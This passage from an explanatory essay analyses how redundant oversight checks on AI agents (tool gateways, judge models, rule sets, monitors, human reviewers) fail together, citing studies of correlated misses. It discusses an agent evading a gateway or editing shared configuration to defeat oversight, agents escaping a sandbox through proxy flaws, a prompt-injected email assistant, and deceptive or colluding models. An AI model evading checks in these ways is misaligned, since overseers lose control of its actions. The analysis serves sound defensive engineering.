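| Model vendor | The gateway's judge model and the monitor use models from one vendor | An update makes both models treat deletions as routine |
| Written policy | Engineers use one document to write the rules for both checks | The document describes the orders table as test data |

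Spare copies would help with few of these because, like the replicas of a tool gateway, they have the same administrator, rules and models as the originals.

Of the five, the written policy is probably the hardest to spot, because no component breaks when the policy is wrong. Carlucci and colleagues examined it with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which studies how ordinary variations in people's work can add up. In their model, the people who set policies and permissions simultaneously influence how developers use the agent, what the agent may do, how staff review its code, and when the monitor raises an alert.

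They describe how all four could weaken together over several months. Staff grant more exceptions to the permission rules and remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. The review requirements stay the same while the agent produces more code. Each decision seems reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, and the gradual weakening leaves no moment of failure to enter in an FMEA.

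The company can also create a sudden gap by replacing the agent's model while the monitor's settings still fit the old one. Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from documents and have not confirmed them inside a company. They suggest tracking figures such as the number and age of permission exceptions to see whether the slow drift is happening.

A shared policy also reduces the benefit of separate configuration files. Suppose that half of the original 0.01 chance of an error comes from the policy and the other half from mistakes in copying it into a file. With separate files, the policy error still disables both checks:

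0.005 + (0.105 × 0.155) ≈ 0.021

The result is worse than the 0.018 for fully independent files, and slightly worse than the 0.020 from halving the monitor's miss rate. To get the full benefit, different people would have to work out which tables need protection, ideally from different evidence. One could use the policy and another the list of tables the company's shop writes to.

### When the specification is wrong

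Kumar and Jha extend this concern to all of oversight, which they divide into five layers: making the agent's behaviour visible, specifying what it may do, enforcing those limits, evaluating the results, and escalating problems to people. They define a specification as people's intentions in a form that software can check. Engineers need the specification to decide what a monitor should flag, which permissions the gateway should grant, what score counts as acceptable, and when to call someone. An error in the specification can therefore spread to every other layer.

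The main illustration is an assistant that drafts emails at a financial firm. An attacker hides an instruction in a news article, and the assistant follows it by drafting an email that tells a client to wire money to the attacker's account. A busy manager sends the email. The assistant's reasoning is visible in the logs, and it has used only the tool it was allowed to use. A daily review finds the problem after the money has gone. Nobody had written a rule that news articles may inform a summary but not lead to recommendations for the client.

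The story is invented, though it follows a documented kind of attack. It supports the argument well when the checks are automatic and only apply written rules. People don't depend on the specification in the same way. The manager could have recognised a suspicious payment without a rule, and the daily review did turn up something odd. A missing rule is a single point of failure only if every check relies on the rules. The company with the coding agent could therefore have someone who knows the business look at a sample of the agent's actions without consulting the policy first.

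Kumar and Jha are building a prototype in which one specification controls enforcement, evaluation and escalation, so the three can't contradict each other. The log records which version of the specification each decision used, so if a version turns out to be wrong, investigators can find every action it allowed. But the design also increases the dependence on the specification that Kumar and Jha warn about. If the specification wrongly lists the orders table as test data, the gateway allows its deletion, the evaluation marks the deletion as correct and no alert goes out. Kumar and Jha expect specification errors to continue and aim to make the resulting failures traceable.

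### Recording failure modes and interfaces

Engineers can't put a dependency in a fault tree if nobody has written it down. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting human oversight, in which designers record what each oversight tool does, under what conditions it might fail, how it connects to the AI system and how it sends information to people. They also record who is responsible, what authority those people have, and which resources or technology could limit them. The template has separate parts for people who watch in real time, those who look for long-term patterns and those who check legal compliance.

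The template can help find single points of failure, although it was not designed for that. If the forms for the gateway and the monitor name the same login service or log store, engineers should add it to both branches of the fault tree.

Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it revealed dependencies and risks that people might otherwise have overlooked. In the hiring example, a box diagram would have shown two checks because two people were formally responsible for oversight, but each might have left a problem to the other.

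This is a modest test, since the template's developers tried it out themselves and didn't compare it with another method. The template also works only if people complete it. The air traffic example describes what the real-time warning systems do and how they signal urgency, but doesn't list how those systems can fail. The template calls for this information, and an engineer looking for single points of failure would need it most.

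### Unknown probabilities

The figures in the worked fault tree are invented, and critics doubt that anyone could replace them with real ones. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because they have records of many similar pumps. A new AI model has no such history, and its behaviour can change with the next release. Carlucci and colleagues argue that every stage of a numerical estimate fails for loss of control over AI, because there is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and there is no mature test of how often a model would attempt one.

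*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI system can create failure paths missing from the diagram. It compares this to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Jackson and colleagues likewise doubt that methods requiring engineers to specify failures in advance can work for AI without major changes.

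One reply is that engineers can find minimal cut sets without knowing any probabilities. The shared configuration file is a single point of failure whether the chance of an error is one in a hundred or one in a million. Engineers can find every cut set in a tree that contains only one event, then decide whether to add an independent check or accept the risk. Much of the value of the worked example came from this step, before any arithmetic.

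The reply is less convincing when a company has to choose between improvements. In the worked example, using separate files was better than halving the monitor's miss rate, but only because the assumed chance of a configuration error was 0.01. Below about 0.007, improving the monitor would be better, and nobody could defend an invented number precisely enough to rule that out. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend estimating in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and writing down the assumptions behind them. That is more honest, but a band from 0.001 to 0.01 includes values on both sides of 0.007. The company would have to decide on other grounds, such as cost, and separating two files may be much cheaper than building a better monitor.

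When an agent or attacker is trying to get past the checks, the events no longer happen by chance. If an agent finds a form of the deletion command that the gateway always misses, the gateway's miss rate for that command is 1 instead of 0.1, and the chance of an unnoticed deletion rises from about 0.024 to about 0.15. More importantly, the cut sets change, because a monitor miss or an unread alert is now enough by itself to let a deletion go unnoticed, which makes the monitor and the alert path single points of failure.

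Engineers can use this as a test that needs no probabilities. They treat every event the agent could cause on purpose as certain, remove those events from the cut sets and look at what remains. If a set becomes empty, the agent can defeat oversight without any other failure occurring. In the example, this would happen if the agent could edit the shared configuration file. The test is deliberately pessimistic because engineers assume the agent will do anything it can, but that assumption is sensible for a small number of irreversible actions.

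Missing events are harder to handle, because cut sets can't include a route that nobody has put in the tree. Describing events by their effect partly helps. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through package proxy flaws that the company didn't know about, but a tree could still have shown the proxy as a single point of failure if it had included the event "an agent makes the proxy fetch something else". This approach covers unknown flaws in parts that engineers have listed, but not parts they have forgotten or ways of working together that they never imagined.

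Engineers can look for parts missing from the fault tree by testing it against the system. In a copy of the system with dummy data, they can switch off one component or shared service at a time, send a harmful deletion through and see whether anyone notices. If the tree shows that the monitor can catch the deletion without the identity service, but no alert arrives when that service is off, the tree is missing a dependency. The engineers can then trace why the alert failed and add the dependency to the tree.

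## Whether redundant checks fail together

The fault tree for the orders table multiplied the tool gateway's miss rate by the monitor's. Most arguments for stacking checks rely on the same multiplication. Suppose a company has ten checks that each miss one harmful action in ten. If their misses are independent, only one harmful action in ten billion gets past all ten. If they all miss the same tenth of harmful actions, one in ten still gets through and nine of the checks are useless. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use these two extremes to argue that developers need to find out which safety techniques fail under the same conditions.

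The multiplication argument comes from hardware, where it often works. Two power supplies usually wear out at different times, so one can take over from the other. But a mistake in a program's design is present in every copy from the start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* therefore warns that what is true of parts that wear out may not be true of software.

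One proposed solution was N-version programming, a form of design diversity in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer.

### Separate authors and shared mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that examines radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult books but not each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further tests and compared their answers with those of a trusted reference program.

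Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. The universities' separate teaching didn't prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Californian program failed all of them too. If the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

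Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two ways this can happen.

Knight and Leveson caution that they tested one small problem and that other programs might behave differently. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. The two had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than multiplying the versions' failure probabilities suggests, not that it was useless.

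In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to five coding agent products, running 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 predicted.

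Using different programming languages often did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare failures in 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller one is sometimes enough. Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to weaknesses in the specification. That explains some of the rarer failures, but the circle mistake looks like an ordinary error in geometry.

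Voting still helped, though less than the averages suggest. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and counted how often the majority was wrong. The average fell from 387 failures per million tests for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, since the other 47 averaged only about 173. Roughly two-thirds of the groups never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419. This suggests that nearly all of them contained at least two programs with the same mistake, which can outvote a correct third program.

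A company that lets three judge models vote on its coding agent's commands could have the same problem, and might prefer to stop the agent whenever the judges disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and switched the signals to red if their results differed. One correct program is then enough to stop a train, but comparing the results can't detect a mistake that both programs share.

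### Cases that are hard for every check

Checks can fail together even if they share no parts and their makers never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that this happens whenever some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose 90% of harmful deletions are easy to recognise and a judge model misses 5% of them. The other 10% look like routine cleaning, and the judge misses 55% of those. Its overall miss rate is:

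0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

A second judge has the same miss rates, and within each group the two judges miss independently. Their joint miss rate is:

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 0.033

Multiplying the overall rates gives only 0.01. The hard deletions cause nearly all of the difference, because a deletion that one judge misses is probably a hard one, which the other judge also has a good chance of missing.

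The rate at which two such checks both miss an action exceeds the product of their overall miss rates by the variance of the difficulty, which measures how much the chance of a miss differs from one action to the next. This variance is zero only if every action is equally hard, so two checks of the same kind are very unlikely to fail independently.

Checks of different kinds may have trouble with different actions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, replaces the variance with a covariance, which is positive if the checks tend to find the same cases hard and negative if each is good at what the other finds hard. Suppose a text rule misses 11% of the deletions that are easy for the judge but only 1% of the hard ones. It also misses 10% overall, but its joint miss rate with the judge is:

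0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0055

This is about half of what independence predicts. It might happen if the hard deletions are commands buried in long, sensible-looking scripts, which a judge could miss but a text search would find.

Ghanem lists six things two AI components may share: training data, model family, training method and vendor, surrounding software, type of method, and the standard they apply. Buying a second judge from another vendor changes only some of these. Both vendors probably trained on much of the same public text, and both judges may receive the same prompt and the same mistaken policy.

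If an agent and its judge come from the same model family, the judge may accept the agent's mistakes for the same reason that the agent made them. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses the AI's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes planted independently. A higher miss rate on the AI's own mistakes would show that the AI and the checker fail together. Ghanem has not yet tested this across models that write, defend and attack software.

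### Rules and judge models on the same actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agents' actions miss the same actions. The preprint uses 1,119 written examples of actions, such as commands and code, 560 of them labeled "block". One check was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for known patterns. The other four were the judge models GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Each check could allow an action, warn about it, block it, or send it to a person for review. Yang hid each example's description from the judges because the descriptions often gave away the threat.

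Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions. In fact, both missed 29, or 5.2%, so Haiku missed about half of the actions that Opus missed.

The rules missed 13.4% of actions on their own. Of the 59 actions that Opus missed, the rules missed 7, or 12%, so they were no more likely to miss an action that Opus had missed. The joint miss rate was 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Adding the rules to Opus removed far more misses than adding Haiku did, although the rules were less accurate than Haiku.

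To compare stacks, Yang calculates how many independent checks would give the same joint miss rate:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean miss rate)

For two checks, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so it is also their mean:

ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) ≈ 1.3

For the rules and Opus, the geometric mean is √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119, and the unrounded joint miss rate is 0.0125:

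ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) ≈ 2.1

Two independent checks score 2, and two checks with equal miss rates that always miss the same actions score 1. If the miss rates differ, the lowest possible score is above 1, about 1.06 for the rules and Opus. The score of 2.1 is so close to 2 that the difference could easily be chance.

The score measures the checks' independence, not their quality. Two independent checks that each miss half of all harmful actions also score 2, but together they let a quarter of those actions through.

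Using judges from different vendors helped little. Yang later added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge on two of the three collections of actions. The DeepSeek model and GPT-5.5 together counted as about 1.3 layers, roughly the same as two Claude models.

A check's own accuracy was also a poor guide to what it added to the other checks. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting requests for review as misses. But the pack caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, yet it caught a few that the judges had missed. A company that tests each check separately could therefore spend money on an improvement that catches nothing the other checks miss.

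Yang also tried to find out why the judges miss the same actions. Shared difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. The rest might come from something the models have in common, such as their training, or from difficulty that Yang's measure didn't capture, but the data can't distinguish between the two.

### How to score a request for review

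A judge that answers "review" neither allows the action nor stops it. GPT-5.5 gave this answer for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other check. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if every review counts as a catch, which makes it the most accurate judge, but 9.8% if every review counts as a miss, about as many as the other judges.

| Stack | Joint misses and equivalent layers if review counts as a catch | The same if review counts as a miss |
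|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 misses, 1.32 layers | 35 misses, 1.32 layers |
| Three Claude judges | 26 misses, 1.47 layers | 32 misses, 1.46 layers |
| All four judges | 5 misses, 1.79 layers | 19 misses, 1.65 layers |
| Rules and Opus | 7 misses, 2.06 layers | 7 misses, 2.09 layers |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 misses, 2.25 layers | 2 misses, 2.77 layers |

Yang reports five conclusions that changed with the scoring, and the table shows another reversal. The four judges together miss fewer actions than the rules and Opus do if a person correctly handles every review, but almost three times as many otherwise.

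Neither way of scoring fits a real company exactly, because reviewers catch only some of the actions sent to them and may never reach others when the queue is long. A company could measure its reviewers' catch rate and weight each review by it. If reviewers stop 60% of such actions, GPT-5.5's 47 reviews would count as about 28 catches. In the meantime, a vendor can make a judge look more accurate by having it return "review" more often, which adds work for the customer but not for the vendor.

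### A judge that changed during the test

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 throughout the main experiment, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. Twelve of these followed a refusal by Opus 5. In 36 of the 50, the only sign of the substitution was the field recording which model answered.

The substitutions were spread unevenly, with Opus 4.8 judging 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so an apparent difference between the collections could have been a difference between models. Yang had planned to use only the answers from whichever version answered most batches, but this would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. The final analysis uses answers from both versions and also reports the results for each separately. The rules remained close to independent of each version.

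Results can vary a lot between model versions. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 5, which missed 95 harmful actions. When Yang repeated the test with fixed versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21, but it also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Some of the difference may be due to changes in how Yang ran the test, since even the same recorded version gave different counts under different conditions. The general pattern was the same in both tests, with pairs of judges sharing many misses and the rules sharing few with any judge.

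A company's test of its judge may therefore not apply to the judge it uses next month. The company should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, log which model answers each call, and repeat the joint test when the model changes. The answers attributed to GPT-5.5 in Yang's study came from an older collection with no such record, so nobody can tell whether another model gave some of them.

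### How far the result reaches

Yang has a stake in the rules because they are the defaults of AgentTrust, a system Yang created. All three main collections of actions also came from that project. The team tuned the rules on one collection and, for another, added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of these two. They missed 52.9% in the third, which covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud accounts and software pipelines.

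Yang discloses these connections, publishes each check's verdicts and lists seven conclusions withdrawn during the work. The later additions to the rules don't seem to explain the result, because an earlier version of the rules was almost as independent of the judges. Someone else should still repeat the test with other rules and actions.

The only collection from an outside team gave a weaker result. Yang tested the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky command scripts. If a warning or a request for review counts as a miss, the rules missed 431 scripts and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each. The rules paired with a judge were slightly closer to always failing together than to failing independently, and pairs of judges were much closer to always failing together. The rules and a judge were again more independent than two judges, but multiplying their miss rates would have greatly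 overstated how safe the pair was.

Even in the main experiment, Yang did not establish independence. The joint miss rate for the rules and Opus is based on only seven actions, and the 95% interval for their score runs from 1.72 to 2.48 layers. Yang set a range in advance for counting two checks as independent, and none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge met that standard. The data therefore show, at most, that no connection was detected.

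More data would help, but the amount needed grows quickly as the target gets stricter. If two checks had jointly missed none of the 560 actions, their true joint miss rate could still have been about 0.5%. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a company would need to test about three million harmful actions without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical systems require.

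Nobody in Yang's study was trying to get past the checks. If an attacker used commands that matched none of the rules, the joint miss rate for the rules and Opus would rise from 1.3% to at least 10.5%, which is Opus's miss rate on its own. It would be higher still if the attacker also knew how to mislead Opus.

These are good reasons to distrust the precise figures, but I would not extend that distrust to the overlap between judges.

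The overlap in misses appeared in every collection, with models from three vendors, and in the repeat with fixed versions. An earlier study by Alotaibi and colleagues, which Yang cites, also found overlapping misses in all 15 pairs of jailbreak defences it could measure, this time against an attacker who adapted to the defences.

### Shared outages and the beta factor

Redundant checks can fail together. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that a shared cause can undo the benefit of redundancy. Reliability engineers often describe such causes with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its partner.

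Suppose the tool gateway uses two replicas of its policy service. Each is unavailable 0.1% of the time, and the gateway needs only one of them. If they fail independently, both are unavailable for:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 0.0001% of the time

Now suppose that a tenth of each replica's downtime comes from shared causes, such as an expired certificate or a bad configuration file. The beta factor is then 0.1. Shared causes stop both replicas for:

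0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the time

The replicas can still fail at the same time for unrelated reasons, but this adds less than 0.0001%. Total downtime is therefore about 0.01%, or 53 minutes a year, compared with 32 seconds if the replicas were independent. At one million actions a day, a gateway that fails open would let about 36,500 actions a year through unchecked instead of 365.

A third replica would hardly change the total if the shared causes stop all three. Making each replica twice as reliable against its own faults would help just as little, but halving the shared causes would halve the total. The company might do this by giving the replicas certificates that expire on different dates, or by applying each new configuration to one replica a day before the other.

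The figure of one tenth is invented, and a company with a new AI gateway has too few outages to estimate the real one well. The company can at least record, each time one replica stops, whether the other stopped too. If both stopped in two of the first ten outages, the true share is still very uncertain, but the company knows that 0.0001% is far too optimistic.

### Training methods with common weaknesses

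The judge, the monitor and the agent may also share weaknesses because their developers trained them in similar ways. Dung and Mai compared seven AI safety techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. They reasoned about each combination from the literature and did not measure how often any two techniques fail together.

Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: training on people's ratings of a model's answers, on another AI's ratings, or on supervision from a weaker system. According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail if a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, if its abilities advance too far or too suddenly, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it. Using all three might therefore add much less safety than using three techniques that fail for different reasons.

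Other combinations look better in theory, such as debate with representation engineering. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model but could fail if the two systems collude. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on a second AI system, but a model that learned to deceive early in training might be able to trick it. Between them, the two techniques cover six of the seven conditions, but both could still fail if a model behaves well in training and then differently in new situations.

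A table like this treats each weakness as present or absent, so two techniques listed with the same weakness can still rarely fail together. Some entries are also doubtful. The table lists no vulnerability to deception or collusion for a technique that breaks hard tasks into smaller ones, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory and expect later evidence to change it. For now, it is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how safe any of them are.

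### When another check does harm

An additional check that works as intended can still make oversight worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear weapons, argues that redundancy makes a system more complex and harder to understand, and that people take less responsibility when they believe someone else will catch a mistake. They may also take greater risks because they feel protected.

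Knight and Leveson also note that redundancy can lower a system's reliability by adding components that can fail. In the running example, a second judge needs its own key, prompt, log and network connection, and it adds its own false alarms. If the company had added the version of Sonnet 4.6 that Yang tested and let it block actions, it might have stopped about one harmless action in five, and programmers would soon have looked for a way around the gateway.

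The effect on responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one engineer, working alone, catches 80% of harmful actions. Two engineers who work independently and equally carefully would catch 96%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 55%, together they catch:

1 − 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.80

The company now pays two people for the same protection one engineer gave it. If the two became any less careful, the company would be better off with just the one engineer.

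One reply is that these effects depend on how a company adds the check. A second check of a different kind is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, so the company may need fewer checks in total. Limiting the agent's database account, for example, is simpler than adding a third judge. But someone then has to understand and maintain two different mechanisms, and a neglected rule set can miss half of what it should catch.

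Assigning each alert to a named engineer addresses the loss of responsibility. Ghanem argues that people should keep accountability and the final authority to halt a system, even where machines can supply independent checks. A second engineer could judge a sample of the same actions without seeing the first engineer's decisions. Planted harmful actions would show whether either engineer has started to rely on the other.

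Somebody also has to be responsible for the joint miss rate. If one team maintains the rules and another maintains the judge, each can meet its own target while both checks miss the same harmful deletions. That person could run every check on the same set of harmful actions each month and send both teams a list of the ones that no check caught.
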